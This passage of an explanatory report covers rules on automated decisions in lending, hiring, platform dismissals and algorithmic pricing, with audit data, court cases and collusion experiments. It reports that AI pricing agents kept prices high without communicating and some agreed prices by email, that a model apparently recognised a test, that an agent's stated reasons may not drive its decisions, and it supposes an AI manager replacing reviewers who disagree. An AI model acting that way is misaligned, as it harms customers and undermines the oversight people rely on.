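That experiment shows what a dishonest lender could do, but it doesn't measure how often honest lenders give wrong explanations. A 2022 study by the research organisation FinRegLab and academics at Stanford was more encouraging. It tested explanation tools from seven companies on consumer lending models. Some tools reliably identified the features behind refusals, but no tool or technique was best for every model and purpose.

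Explanation methods can also disagree even when nobody manipulates them. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods on four datasets, including the German credit data, and found that they often differed about which features mattered most. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed for the paper, 21 had often run into such disagreements. Many practitioners settled them by rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method. A lender can therefore choose whichever accurate-looking explanation is least embarrassing. The law could limit this choice by making lenders state their method and baseline, which neither the GDPR nor Regulation B expressly requires.

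There is less evidence on whether explanations help the people who receive them. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) tested four styles of explanation in imagined cases, including a loan application, with 19 people in a laboratory and 325 and 65 in two online experiments. The style affected how fair a decision seemed mainly when the same person could compare several styles. A refused borrower normally sees only one. The study measured perceived fairness, and an explanation can seem fair without being accurate or useful.

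Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021) ran a field experiment with more than 400,000 Americans who had student loans, some of whom received messages saying they could look up their credit score. Recipients made fewer late payments, were less likely to overestimate their score, and saw their scores rise by less than a point on average. This suggests that information about credit can change behaviour a little, but the messages did not explain why anyone was refused credit, and many recipients never looked up their score.

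The person who reviews a contested decision needs to understand the model too. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting what it would do, but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. If loan officers react the same way, showing them the model's workings won't be enough to make their review meaningful. Reviewing the decisions of an AI agent that reasons in words about loans is also difficult, because its written reasons may not be the ones that determined the result.

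Even an accurate explanation covers only one person. Carla can check whether the lender recorded her debt correctly, but she can't see whether it approved men with the same debt and late payment. To find that out, someone has to compare many applicants' results.

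## Automated hiring and dismissal, and what audits have found

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) allows employers to screen job applicants with software only if an independent auditor has tested the software for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a simple output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation to interview someone. It applies only if the employer relies heavily on that output, meaning it considers nothing else, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. A company that weights the software's score at 40 per cent, an interview at 40 and references at 20 doesn't need an audit, but it would need one if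 it raised the score to 45 per cent and lowered the interview to 35. An AI manager that chooses its own staff, as Luna did in San Francisco, would probably need an audit too.

Employers must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and tell them which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the law doesn't require employers to offer one. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

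### What an impact ratio measures

Suppose a tool selects 30 per cent of male applicants for interview and 18 per cent of female applicants. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, so the impact ratio for women is 18/30, or 0.6. The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

American employment lawyers use 0.8 as a rule of thumb, known as the four-fifths rule. A lower ratio suggests that a practice may have a disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it to. The tool in the example would have had to select 24 women to reach 0.8.

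If an audit finds a ratio of 0.6, Local Law 144 requires the employer only to publish it with the number of applicants, the selection rates and the source of the data. The employer can then keep using the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the official guide to the law, confirms that a bad result does not trigger "any specific actions". It adds that federal, state and city discrimination laws still apply. A rejected woman could therefore sue, and the employer could answer that the tool measures something the job really requires. The ratio can't settle that dispute because it doesn't account for applicants' qualifications.

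The ratio is also unreliable for small groups. In the worked example that accompanies the city's rules, Native American and Alaska Native women are the only combination of sex and race with a ratio below 0.8. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women, for a ratio of 0.789, and one more selection would have raised it to about 0.90. The rules allow auditors to exclude any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, so an auditor could have left these women out.

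A different problem arises if the tool scores applicants without selecting any. The auditor then calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer interviews only the people at the very top. In this invented case, the two groups do equally well by the official measure:

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | |
| Score above the median | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
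| Among the 20 highest scores | 15 | 5 | 0.33 |

An auditor who did only the minimum would report a ratio of 1.0, although someone in group A was three times as likely to get an interview.

Employers that use the same tool can also share an audit based on their pooled data, provided each has contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. They don't have to be hiring for similar jobs. The pooled average can therefore hide one employer's poor ratio.

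### Few published audits, and no way to count the missing ones

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether a job seeker could find these audits. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit.

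The study doesn't show how many of the roughly 95 per cent of employers without a published audit were breaking the law. Some might have been acting lawfully, because they didn't use such software or gave its score too little weight for the law to apply. Others might not have heard of the law, might still have been looking for an auditor, or might have received a bad result and kept it private. Some might have posted the audit where nobody would find it. An outsider can't distinguish between these cases, because all they see is a website without an audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

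They also emailed the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used hiring algorithms elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, so the law changed what at least one employer did.

The audits that employers did publish look suspiciously good. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that threshold. Several audit firms said that clients had paid for a required audit and then declined to post it. One employer in New York had published an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups but took it down before the students began their search, for reasons Wright and colleagues could not establish.

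Employers have a reason to hide bad results. An employer that uses a tool without a published audit faces at most $547,500 a year in city fines, at $1,500 a day. If it publishes a ratio of 0.6, a rejected applicant can use that as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost the employer far more. Federal regulators are a smaller threat than in 2023, because President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but private lawsuits remain possible.

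The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. It also came from a list that included employers already known to have published an audit, so the true rate of publication may have been lower than 5 per cent.

### What the state found when it checked the city

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 and, in findings published in December 2025, judged it to be poor. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

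Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. The department had a formal procedure for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but had mostly used neither. All 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits. The comparison therefore shows only how well the city read published audits and doesn't cover employers that had published none.

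The city relied on complaints to find those, but the complaint system barely worked. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the right department. One operator advised the caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law. A software vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that three of the twelve test calls succeeded and that there were only two real complaints in two years.

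Better telephone operators would solve only part of the problem. The city's guide asks people who complain to name the tool and describe its type, but rejected applicants rarely know either, or even whether software was involved.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. The lack of evidence is a weak argument, since the department had hardly looked. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 potential problems. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt report that it has this power but rarely uses it.

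### Uber's human reviewers

Local Law 144 covers hiring and promotion but not dismissal. The best-known rulings on automated dismissal come from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which decided three linked cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola on 4 April 2023. The drivers who brought the cases relied on the GDPR's rules about automated decisions and access to personal data.

Uber accused four drivers, three in Britain and one in Portugal, of fraud and deactivated their accounts, which ended their work for the company. The drivers challenged the deactivations. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, notes that there had been no personal contact. In the other two cases, drivers wanted to know how Uber and Ola had used their data. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the court found that the legal test for automation was met by decisions including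 assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers and calculating the probability that a driver was committing fraud.

Uber argued that the deactivations weren't automated, because its employees had reviewed them. The lower court accepted this, but the appeal court found that the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted by the London barristers Fountain Court Chambers, 2023). European data protection authorities had advised in 2018 that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A reviewer could hardly do that for an accusation of fraud without asking the driver what happened.

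The court ordered Uber to tell the drivers how it had reached its decisions. The drivers' union ADCU, which supported the case, reports that Uber had to disclose the factors it had considered and their weights, so that drivers could contest the result. Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* reports that the companies also had to disclose fraud scores and earnings profiles. Despite that headline, the cases concerned data and automated decisions, not employment status. The court rejected the argument that disclosure would expose trade secrets and weaken security. Two years later, in the credit case from Vienna, the EU's highest court was more cautious and left judges and regulators to weigh such secrets case by case.

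In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to give two drivers the required information on time, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The €584,000 alone was more than an employer in New York could owe for using an unaudited tool on every applicant for a year. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that the Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for using automated systems to dismiss drivers.

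Simet and Bacciarelli also cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared. If the answers are accurate, roughly one in seven of the workers surveyed had lost access to their job over an unfounded accusation. People with a grievance may also have been more willing to respond.

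### European rules for platform work

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, turns much of the Amsterdam court's reasoning into general rules for companies that organise work through an app. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive presumes that a platform employs the people whose work it controls, unless the platform proves otherwise. But its main rules on algorithms also protect self-employed workers.

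Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and which factors matter. They may not process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. Software may recommend a dismissal, but only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close an account. The worker must receive written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

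Under the directive, reviewers must also have the training and authority to override the software, and the platform may not dismiss or punish them for doing so. At least every two years, the platform must involve workers' representatives in evaluating how its systems affect working conditions.

That evaluation can cover harms that New York's audits would miss. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the food-delivery company Deliveroo had acted unlawfully because its system gave riders who missed shifts less access to future work, even if they had been ill or on strike. An auditor comparing men with women, or one ethnic group with another, might have found nothing wrong, whereas a union representative would probably have asked immediately how the system treated strikes.

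Few countries met the directive's deadline. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, citing a count by the news site EUobserver. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had listed the same countries except Lithuania. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had carried out parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. *Polska zmaga się z unijną dyrektywą o pracy platformowej* (Kowalik, 2026) discusses a Polish draft that appeared in the autumn. Germany and Denmark had not published a draft by 1 December.

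The delay matters because workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their own country has implemented it. A courier in Berlin still has to rely on the GDPR, as the Amsterdam drivers did. Many German couriers face a further difficulty because they work for subcontractors, not directly for the platform. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) argues that Germany should ban subcontracting in food delivery when it implements the directive.

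### Colorado's retreat and California's two sets of rules

Colorado passed a broader law than New York's in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems and to assess the systems' impact every year. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the repeal to complaints from industry and the federal government that the law was too restrictive. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal judge blocked the law's enforcement on 27 April 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May.

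Colorado's new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by the AI developer xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covers software that "materially influences" important decisions, including those about jobs. Companies must give notice, keep records, provide information after an adverse decision and allow some human review. Morrison Foerster (2026) confirms that the earlier act's duty of care and impact assessments are gone, so employers have less of a duty to look for problems beforehand. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

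In October 2025, California's Civil Rights Council amended its employment regulations to specify how discrimination law applies to automated decisions. Employers must keep the data from their systems for four years. They don't have to commission an audit, but in a discrimination case a court can consider whether they tested for bias, how thorough and recent the tests were, and how they responded to the results. An employer that found an impact ratio of 0.6 and ignored it would have a weaker defense than one that fixed the tool, whereas Local Law 144 treats both the same.

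California's privacy agency has separate rules for larger businesses that use software to make significant decisions about people, including hiring, pay and dismissal. These businesses must notify people in advance and explain on request how the software produced its result. They must also let people opt out, with several exceptions, including when the business offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Businesses already using such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

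The privacy rules apply only if software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can't avoid them by having someone click "accept", because a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Uber's reviewers would probably have failed this test. But businesses still judge, at least at first, whether their own reviewers pass, so California may also see null compliance.

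### What an effective audit or reviewer needs

The New York evidence suggests that audits need competent reviewers as much as competent auditors, since the city missed most of the potential problems that the Comptroller's staff saw in the same audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A published audit is therefore of little use until someone has checked those choices.

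Wright and colleagues recommend that the law cover any software that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how much weight the employer claims to give the score, and that employers file their audits in one public place. A missing audit would then be much more informative, although investigators would still need the power to find out which employers use the software. Wright and colleagues also suggest setting a minimum impact ratio, which would give the audits consequences. On its own, a minimum would strengthen the incentive to hide bad results, so it makes sense only after the other two changes. Employers might also adjust a tool until it just passed the official measure, which would not help applicants much if the measure ignored the top of the ranking.

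The Amsterdam case suggests judging human review by what the reviewers are able to do. A reviewer of a dismissal needs the evidence behind it, the worker's side of the story, enough time, and the authority to reject it. A company's records can provide some evidence of whether the review is real. Suppose a platform's reviewers approve all 1,000 deactivations the software proposes in a year, and 450 of those workers are later cleared, close to the rate in the Texas survey. The reviewers caught none of the 450 mistakes. If nobody appeals, the same approval rate is harder to interpret, because the software might have been right. An auditor could test the reviewers by slipping in invented cases with obvious errors and counting how many they reject.

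Reviewers also need protection from whoever dislikes their decisions. An AI agent managing a company might choose the contractor who reviews its dismissals and judge that contractor by cost and speed. It could replace a reviewer who disagreed too often, even without intending to weaken the review. The Platform Work Directive's ban on punishing reviewers would apply to such a company if it were a labour platform. At other AI-run companies, reviewers would have the same protection only if the owner or a regulator appointed them.

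## Pricing algorithms that learn not to compete

Pricing software can slightly overcharge every customer in a market. Unlike someone rejected by a biased hiring tool or hastily dismissed, a driver who pays 4 cents a litre too much for petrol has no specific decision to contest. The harm can also occur without anyone intending it. In simulated markets, programs given only the goal of earning a profit have learned to keep prices high together without exchanging messages.

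Economists call this tacit collusion. Each seller keeps its price high without any agreement, because the others would retaliate against a cut and the price war would cost it more than the cut had earned. In an ordinary cartel, sellers agree on a price, as some AI agents did by email in Andon Labs' vending machine games.

### How two programs learned to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two sellers, each with its own pricing program. They first calculated two benchmarks. The competitive price is what each seller would charge if it took the other's price as given and cared only about today's profit. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both sellers would charge. Every round then went as follows:

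1. Both programs choose a price at the same moment from a list of 15, which runs from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price.
2. Simulated customers mostly buy the cheaper product, though some prefer one seller's or buy nothing.
3. Each program receives its own profit and both prices, and adjusts its estimate of how well its price works.
4. The next round starts, with each program remembering only the last pair of prices.

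The programs used Q-learning, a method of trial and error. Each program had a table with a row for every pair of prices the two sellers might have charged in the last round and a column for each of the 15 prices it could charge now, which makes 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell held an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging that price after that pair of prices. The program chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate.

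After each round, the program updates one estimate by taking a weighted average of the old estimate and the new information. Suppose Ana's pricing program has an estimate of $1,000 for selling lamps at $40, and gives new information a weight of 15 per cent. It charges $40 and earns $60. The highest estimate for any price in the resulting situation is $1,100, which the program reduces by 5 per cent, to $1,045, because that money comes later. The new information is worth $60 + $1,045 = $1,105, so the new estimate is 0.85 × $1,000 + 0.15 × $1,105, or about $1,016. Because the calculation includes the next situation, a price that leads to a price war gradually gets a lower estimate, even if it sells a lot of lamps today.

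Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome with the profit gain:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Say two lamp shops would each earn $1,000 a week if they competed and $1,500 if one owner controlled both. If each actually earns $1,425, the profit gain is 425 ÷ 500, or 0.85, on a scale from 0 (full competition) to 1 (perfect collusion). Profits are then 42.5 per cent higher than under competition, not 85 per cent higher.

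Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, the average profit gain ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. In the combination that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, the gain was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

High prices alone would not prove collusion, because badly trained programs might have failed to find a better price. So once prices had settled, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its own price in the next round. In a typical case, with a unit cost of 1, it lowered its price from 1.78 to about 1.54, still above the competitive price of roughly 1.47. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds.

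In the lamp shop example, Ana might earn $1,700 in the week she cuts her price, then $1,150, $1,250 and $1,350 in the next three weeks before returning to $1,425. She would lose $525 over those three weeks after gaining only $275 in the first. In the experiment, retaliation made the price cut unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. Programs that had no memory, and so could not retaliate, set almost competitive prices, which is good evidence that retaliation kept prices up.

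### How long the learning takes

Critics usually object that the programs in this experiment learned far too slowly to matter. With one set of mid-range settings, the programs took an average of 850,000 rounds to reach stable behavior. Ana's program changes its price forty times a day, so it would need about 58 years.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the programs have finished learning, and that a company could train its program in a simulation first. The second reply is only partly convincing. When the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, because each original pair had found its own way of coordinating. The gain then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though not quite to its old level.

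Language models largely remove the problem, since they have already learned about business from text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in nearly the same market. The agents couldn't communicate, and nobody told them that their competitor was also software. Each received up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own earlier notes. By the end of 300 rounds, which would take Ana's program about a week, prices were well above the competitive level.

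### The wording of an instruction

Fish and colleagues gave the agents one of two instructions, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. One included a warning against "actions which undermine profitability", and the other included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Prices were above the competitive level under both instructions, but they were much higher under the one with the warning, and profits there were close to those of a monopoly. A shopkeeper could easily write that warning without thinking about competitors.

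A possible reason is that agents with the warning about profitability wrote more often in their notes about avoiding price wars. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup, and fell by about as much when the sentence was about undercutting the competitor.

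This is hard to fix by rewording the agents' instructions. When Fish and colleagues told agents that profit now was better than profit later, which should weaken the threat of retaliation, prices barely changed and the agents mentioned price wars more often. Asking the model about collusion doesn't help either. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in October 2024, it replied that it would not help a seller collude.

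In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instruction that had produced the higher prices. The average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, a profit gain of about 0.43. The newer model colluded less than GPT-4 had under the same instruction, but its profits were still well above the competitive level.

### Markets where the sellers differ

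Real competitors rarely use identical software with identical instructions. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how much such differences matter, mostly with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model. They told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" agents to maximise it over a short one.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
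|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal data on past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

These figures measure prices, so they can't be compared directly with profit gains. Most differences between the sellers weakened collusion, and a fifth seller almost ended it. A difference in model size did not help customers, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed.

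The results partly conflict with those of Fish and colleagues, who found high prices even when the two sellers had different instructions. But their agents differed less, since both pursued long-run profit. The experiments suggest that the risk of high prices is greatest where two or three sellers use similar software for similar ends, and small in a market with many different sellers. Two petrol stations on the same road are therefore a greater concern than a lamp seller on a large website, who probably has too many rivals for prices to stay high.

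All of these markets are very simple, with mostly stable demand, one product per seller and no bankruptcies. Calvano and colleagues found that collusion survived random changes in demand fairly well, but the profit gain dropped below 0.60 when a competitor entered and left the market at random. More realistic markets can also create new ways to harm buyers. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which an online platform and its sellers, learning separately, both came to exploit the biases of AI shopping assistants.

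### German petrol stations

The main evidence from a real market is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of German petrol stations. The stations' prices are public, and they could buy AI pricing software from about 2017. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in an article of the same name.

No list showed which stations had bought the software, so the researchers looked for stations that suddenly changed their prices more often, or reacted differently to competitors, oil prices or the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed most sharply within the same four weeks. About a fifth of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

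Stations that buy pricing software may differ from other stations in ways that also affect their profits. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software, since the brand's head office might subsidise it.

Adopting pricing algorithms raised stations' margins by about 15 per cent on average, but not at stations without a local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted an algorithm. They were then almost 40 per cent higher than in markets where no station had.

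Stations without competitors gained nothing from the software. They could have profited too if it raised margins by working out when drivers would pay more, so the pattern suggests weaker competition. Clark and Ershov also report that in markets where every station had adopted the software, stations became quicker to match a competitor's price cut but no more likely to follow an increase. This resembles the retaliation in the experiments, although a station that wants to keep its customers would also match a cut.

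The study's evidence that the software reduced competition is stronger than its evidence of how. It can't show whether the stations used separate programs or the same one, and a shared program could coordinate prices without any learning of the kind Calvano and colleagues found. A brand might also have changed its pricing strategy when it adopted the software. Clark and Ershov emphasise that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any brand or software company.

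### When a high price is illegal

Suppose every lamp shop in Ana's city charges $40 for a lamp that would cost $32 in a competitive market. Customers overpay by $8 whatever the reason, but the law treats the reasons very differently.

The owners may have agreed on $40 and told their software to hold that price. This is ordinary price-fixing, and Clark and Ershov report that competition authorities see no need for new laws against it. AI managers that agree on a price by email also leave written evidence. Fish and colleagues cite a May 2026 warning from Daniel Glad, an official in charge of criminal enforcement at the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, that blaming the model does not count as compliance.

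Alternatively, the shops may never have spoken to each other but all send their sales figures to one pricing service, which recommends $40 to each. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the service as the hub. It can be illegal, but someone has to prove that using the service amounted to an agreement or an unlawful exchange of information.

Finally, each shop may use its own program, and the programs may have learned separately that $40 is the most profitable price. According to Clark and Ershov, most countries' competition laws do not prohibit a company from adopting pricing software on its own, even if tacit collusion follows. Authorities look for communication between competitors because a high price can have innocent causes, such as rising costs, but in this case they would find no communication.

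A court would also find it difficult to write an order to stop this. The programs keep prices high by answering a price cut with another cut, but competing shops do the same. An order telling Ana's program never to match a competitor's cut would shield that competitor from price competition.

### RealPage and the landlords

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. By 2023 it faced more than 20 private lawsuits. The Justice Department then sued it too, in one of the first cases over alleged collusion through software (Reuters, *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing*, 2025).

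The Justice Department alleged that RealPage's software used confidential information from competing landlords to set rents, and that it had features that limited rent cuts and aligned competitors' prices. The department also alleged that RealPage held meetings where landlords shared sensitive information.

The two sides announced a settlement in November 2025. Rico (2025) reports that RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. Its software may no longer use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may still train its models on such data if it is at least 12 months old, but the models can't estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. The company must also remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts, stop collecting sensitive information through market surveys, and accept a monitor for three years. A federal judge in North Carolina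 approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). By July the judge had also entered a final judgment by consent against LivCor, one of the landlords in the case (Mealey's, *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute*, 2026).

Both sides of the dispute have described the settlement as weak. A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* (2025) called it "a green light" for algorithmic price-fixing throughout the economy. *Rent Price Fixing?* (2025), by the law firm Morris, Manning & Martin, told landlords they could carry on "mostly with business as usual".

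The settlement of the federal case against RealPage removes the live exchange of confidential data that set its software apart from a landlord's own spreadsheet. But landlords can still use software that tracks advertised rents. If such programs learn to avoid price wars, tenants could pay just as much and have no grounds to sue. Because the case ended without a trial, it also provides little guidance on when a shared pricing service breaks the law.

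### California's law on shared algorithms

California's AB 325 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to all kinds of business, not just housing. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method, including software, that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price (GovBuddy, *AB 325*, 2025). The data can be public (Alston & Bird, 2025). The definition of a price includes workers' pay, so the law also covers a shared service that recommends wages.

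The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing someone else to adopt the algorithm's recommended price, but does not define coercion. A pricing service that cut off shops for rejecting its recommendations might be coercing them.

If Ana and her main competitor both use the same language model to check each other's websites and set prices, the model probably counts as a common pricing algorithm. But neither has broken AB 325, because they didn't agree on anything or coerce anyone. For this reason, Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* (2025) doubts that the law prohibits much that was legal before.

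An earlier draft, which LegiPlex (2025) reproduces, went further by banning any pricing algorithm that used competitors' confidential data or had been trained on it, with no mention of an agreement. Legislators dropped that rule.

The more important change may be procedural. In federal court, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard Creates Uncertainty on Coercive Uses* (2025), a plaintiff alleging a price-fixing conspiracy generally has to present facts that rule out independent action. That is hard to do before seeing the defendant's records. In California, a plaintiff now only has to show that an agreement is plausible. More customers should therefore get far enough in a lawsuit to demand a company's pricing records, although they still have to prove an agreement in order to win. The California Division of Petroleum Market Oversight seems to have expected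 the law to affect the fuel industry, since it wrote to fuel sellers about it in November 2025 (*Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026*, 2025).

### New York's notice to shoppers

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act covers a different practice, in which a company uses a customer's personal data to set that customer's price. Since 10 November 2025, companies that do this have had to display the notice "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" (Regulatory Oversight, *New York Begins Enforcing Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act*, 2025).

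The notice doesn't have to state which data the company used or whether other customers pay less. Insurers, many financial companies and ride fares based only on distance and time are exempt, according to Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price* (2026). In January 2026 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, wrote to the grocery delivery company Instacart after reports that shoppers saw different prices for the same products in the same stores. She questioned whether its notices were clear enough.

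Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Imposes New Disclosure Requirements on Businesses* (2026) explains that she must send a company a letter giving it time to comply before a court can impose penalties of up to $1,000 per violation. A company therefore risks little by waiting for the letter.

The act doesn't apply to tacit collusion. If two petrol stations charge every driver the same inflated price, they haven't used anyone's personal data, so they don't need a notice.

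### Which remedies could reach separate programs

| Remedy | Example | Likely effect on programs that learn separately |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | New York's notice | None if all customers pay the same price |
| Limits on data sharing | RealPage settlement | Small if competitors' prices are public |
| Testing | A regulator simulates a price cut | Could reveal retaliation |
| Ban on confidential data | California's dropped draft | Small if competitors' prices are public |
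| Ban on automated pricing | Hypothetical | Large, but it would also slow down price cuts |

Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal data as support for restricting what competitors share. In their experiment, however, the restricted data was a competitor's past prices, which anyone can collect from a website or a petrol station's sign. Hiding those prices would hurt customers who compare them. German drivers can look up the cheapest station because all stations' prices are public, but the same data lets every station's software detect a price cut at once.

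Testing is more promising. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a company's pricing program and run it in a simulation of its market, which they could not do with a human manager. Clark and Ershov would also consider testing the program before the company uses it. The tester could make a simulated competitor cut its price and see whether the program retaliates and then leads prices back up. The return to high prices would be more suspicious than the retaliation, since competitive sellers also match price cuts.

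Such a test could still miss a lot of collusion. The re-pairing experiment suggests that a program may collude very little with an unfamiliar partner at first, so the tester would need the competitors' real programs and enough time for them to adapt. With a language model, the tester would also need the company's exact instructions, and the model might recognise that it was being tested, as Claude Fable 5.2 apparently did with the simulated vending machine. Even a clear failure would have no legal consequence unless a legislature made some pricing patterns unlawful without requiring proof of an agreement between companies.

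A ban on automated pricing would be simple to understand, but it would also stop Ana's program from lowering prices when lamps get cheaper or a competitor cuts first. Competition authorities can already block mergers, without this drawback. Keppo and colleagues suggest that authorities consider whether a merger would make the remaining sellers' pricing software more alike. In their experiment, going from five sellers to four raised the markup over the competitive price from 3 to 11 per cent.

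## Automated trading and hard limits on what software may do

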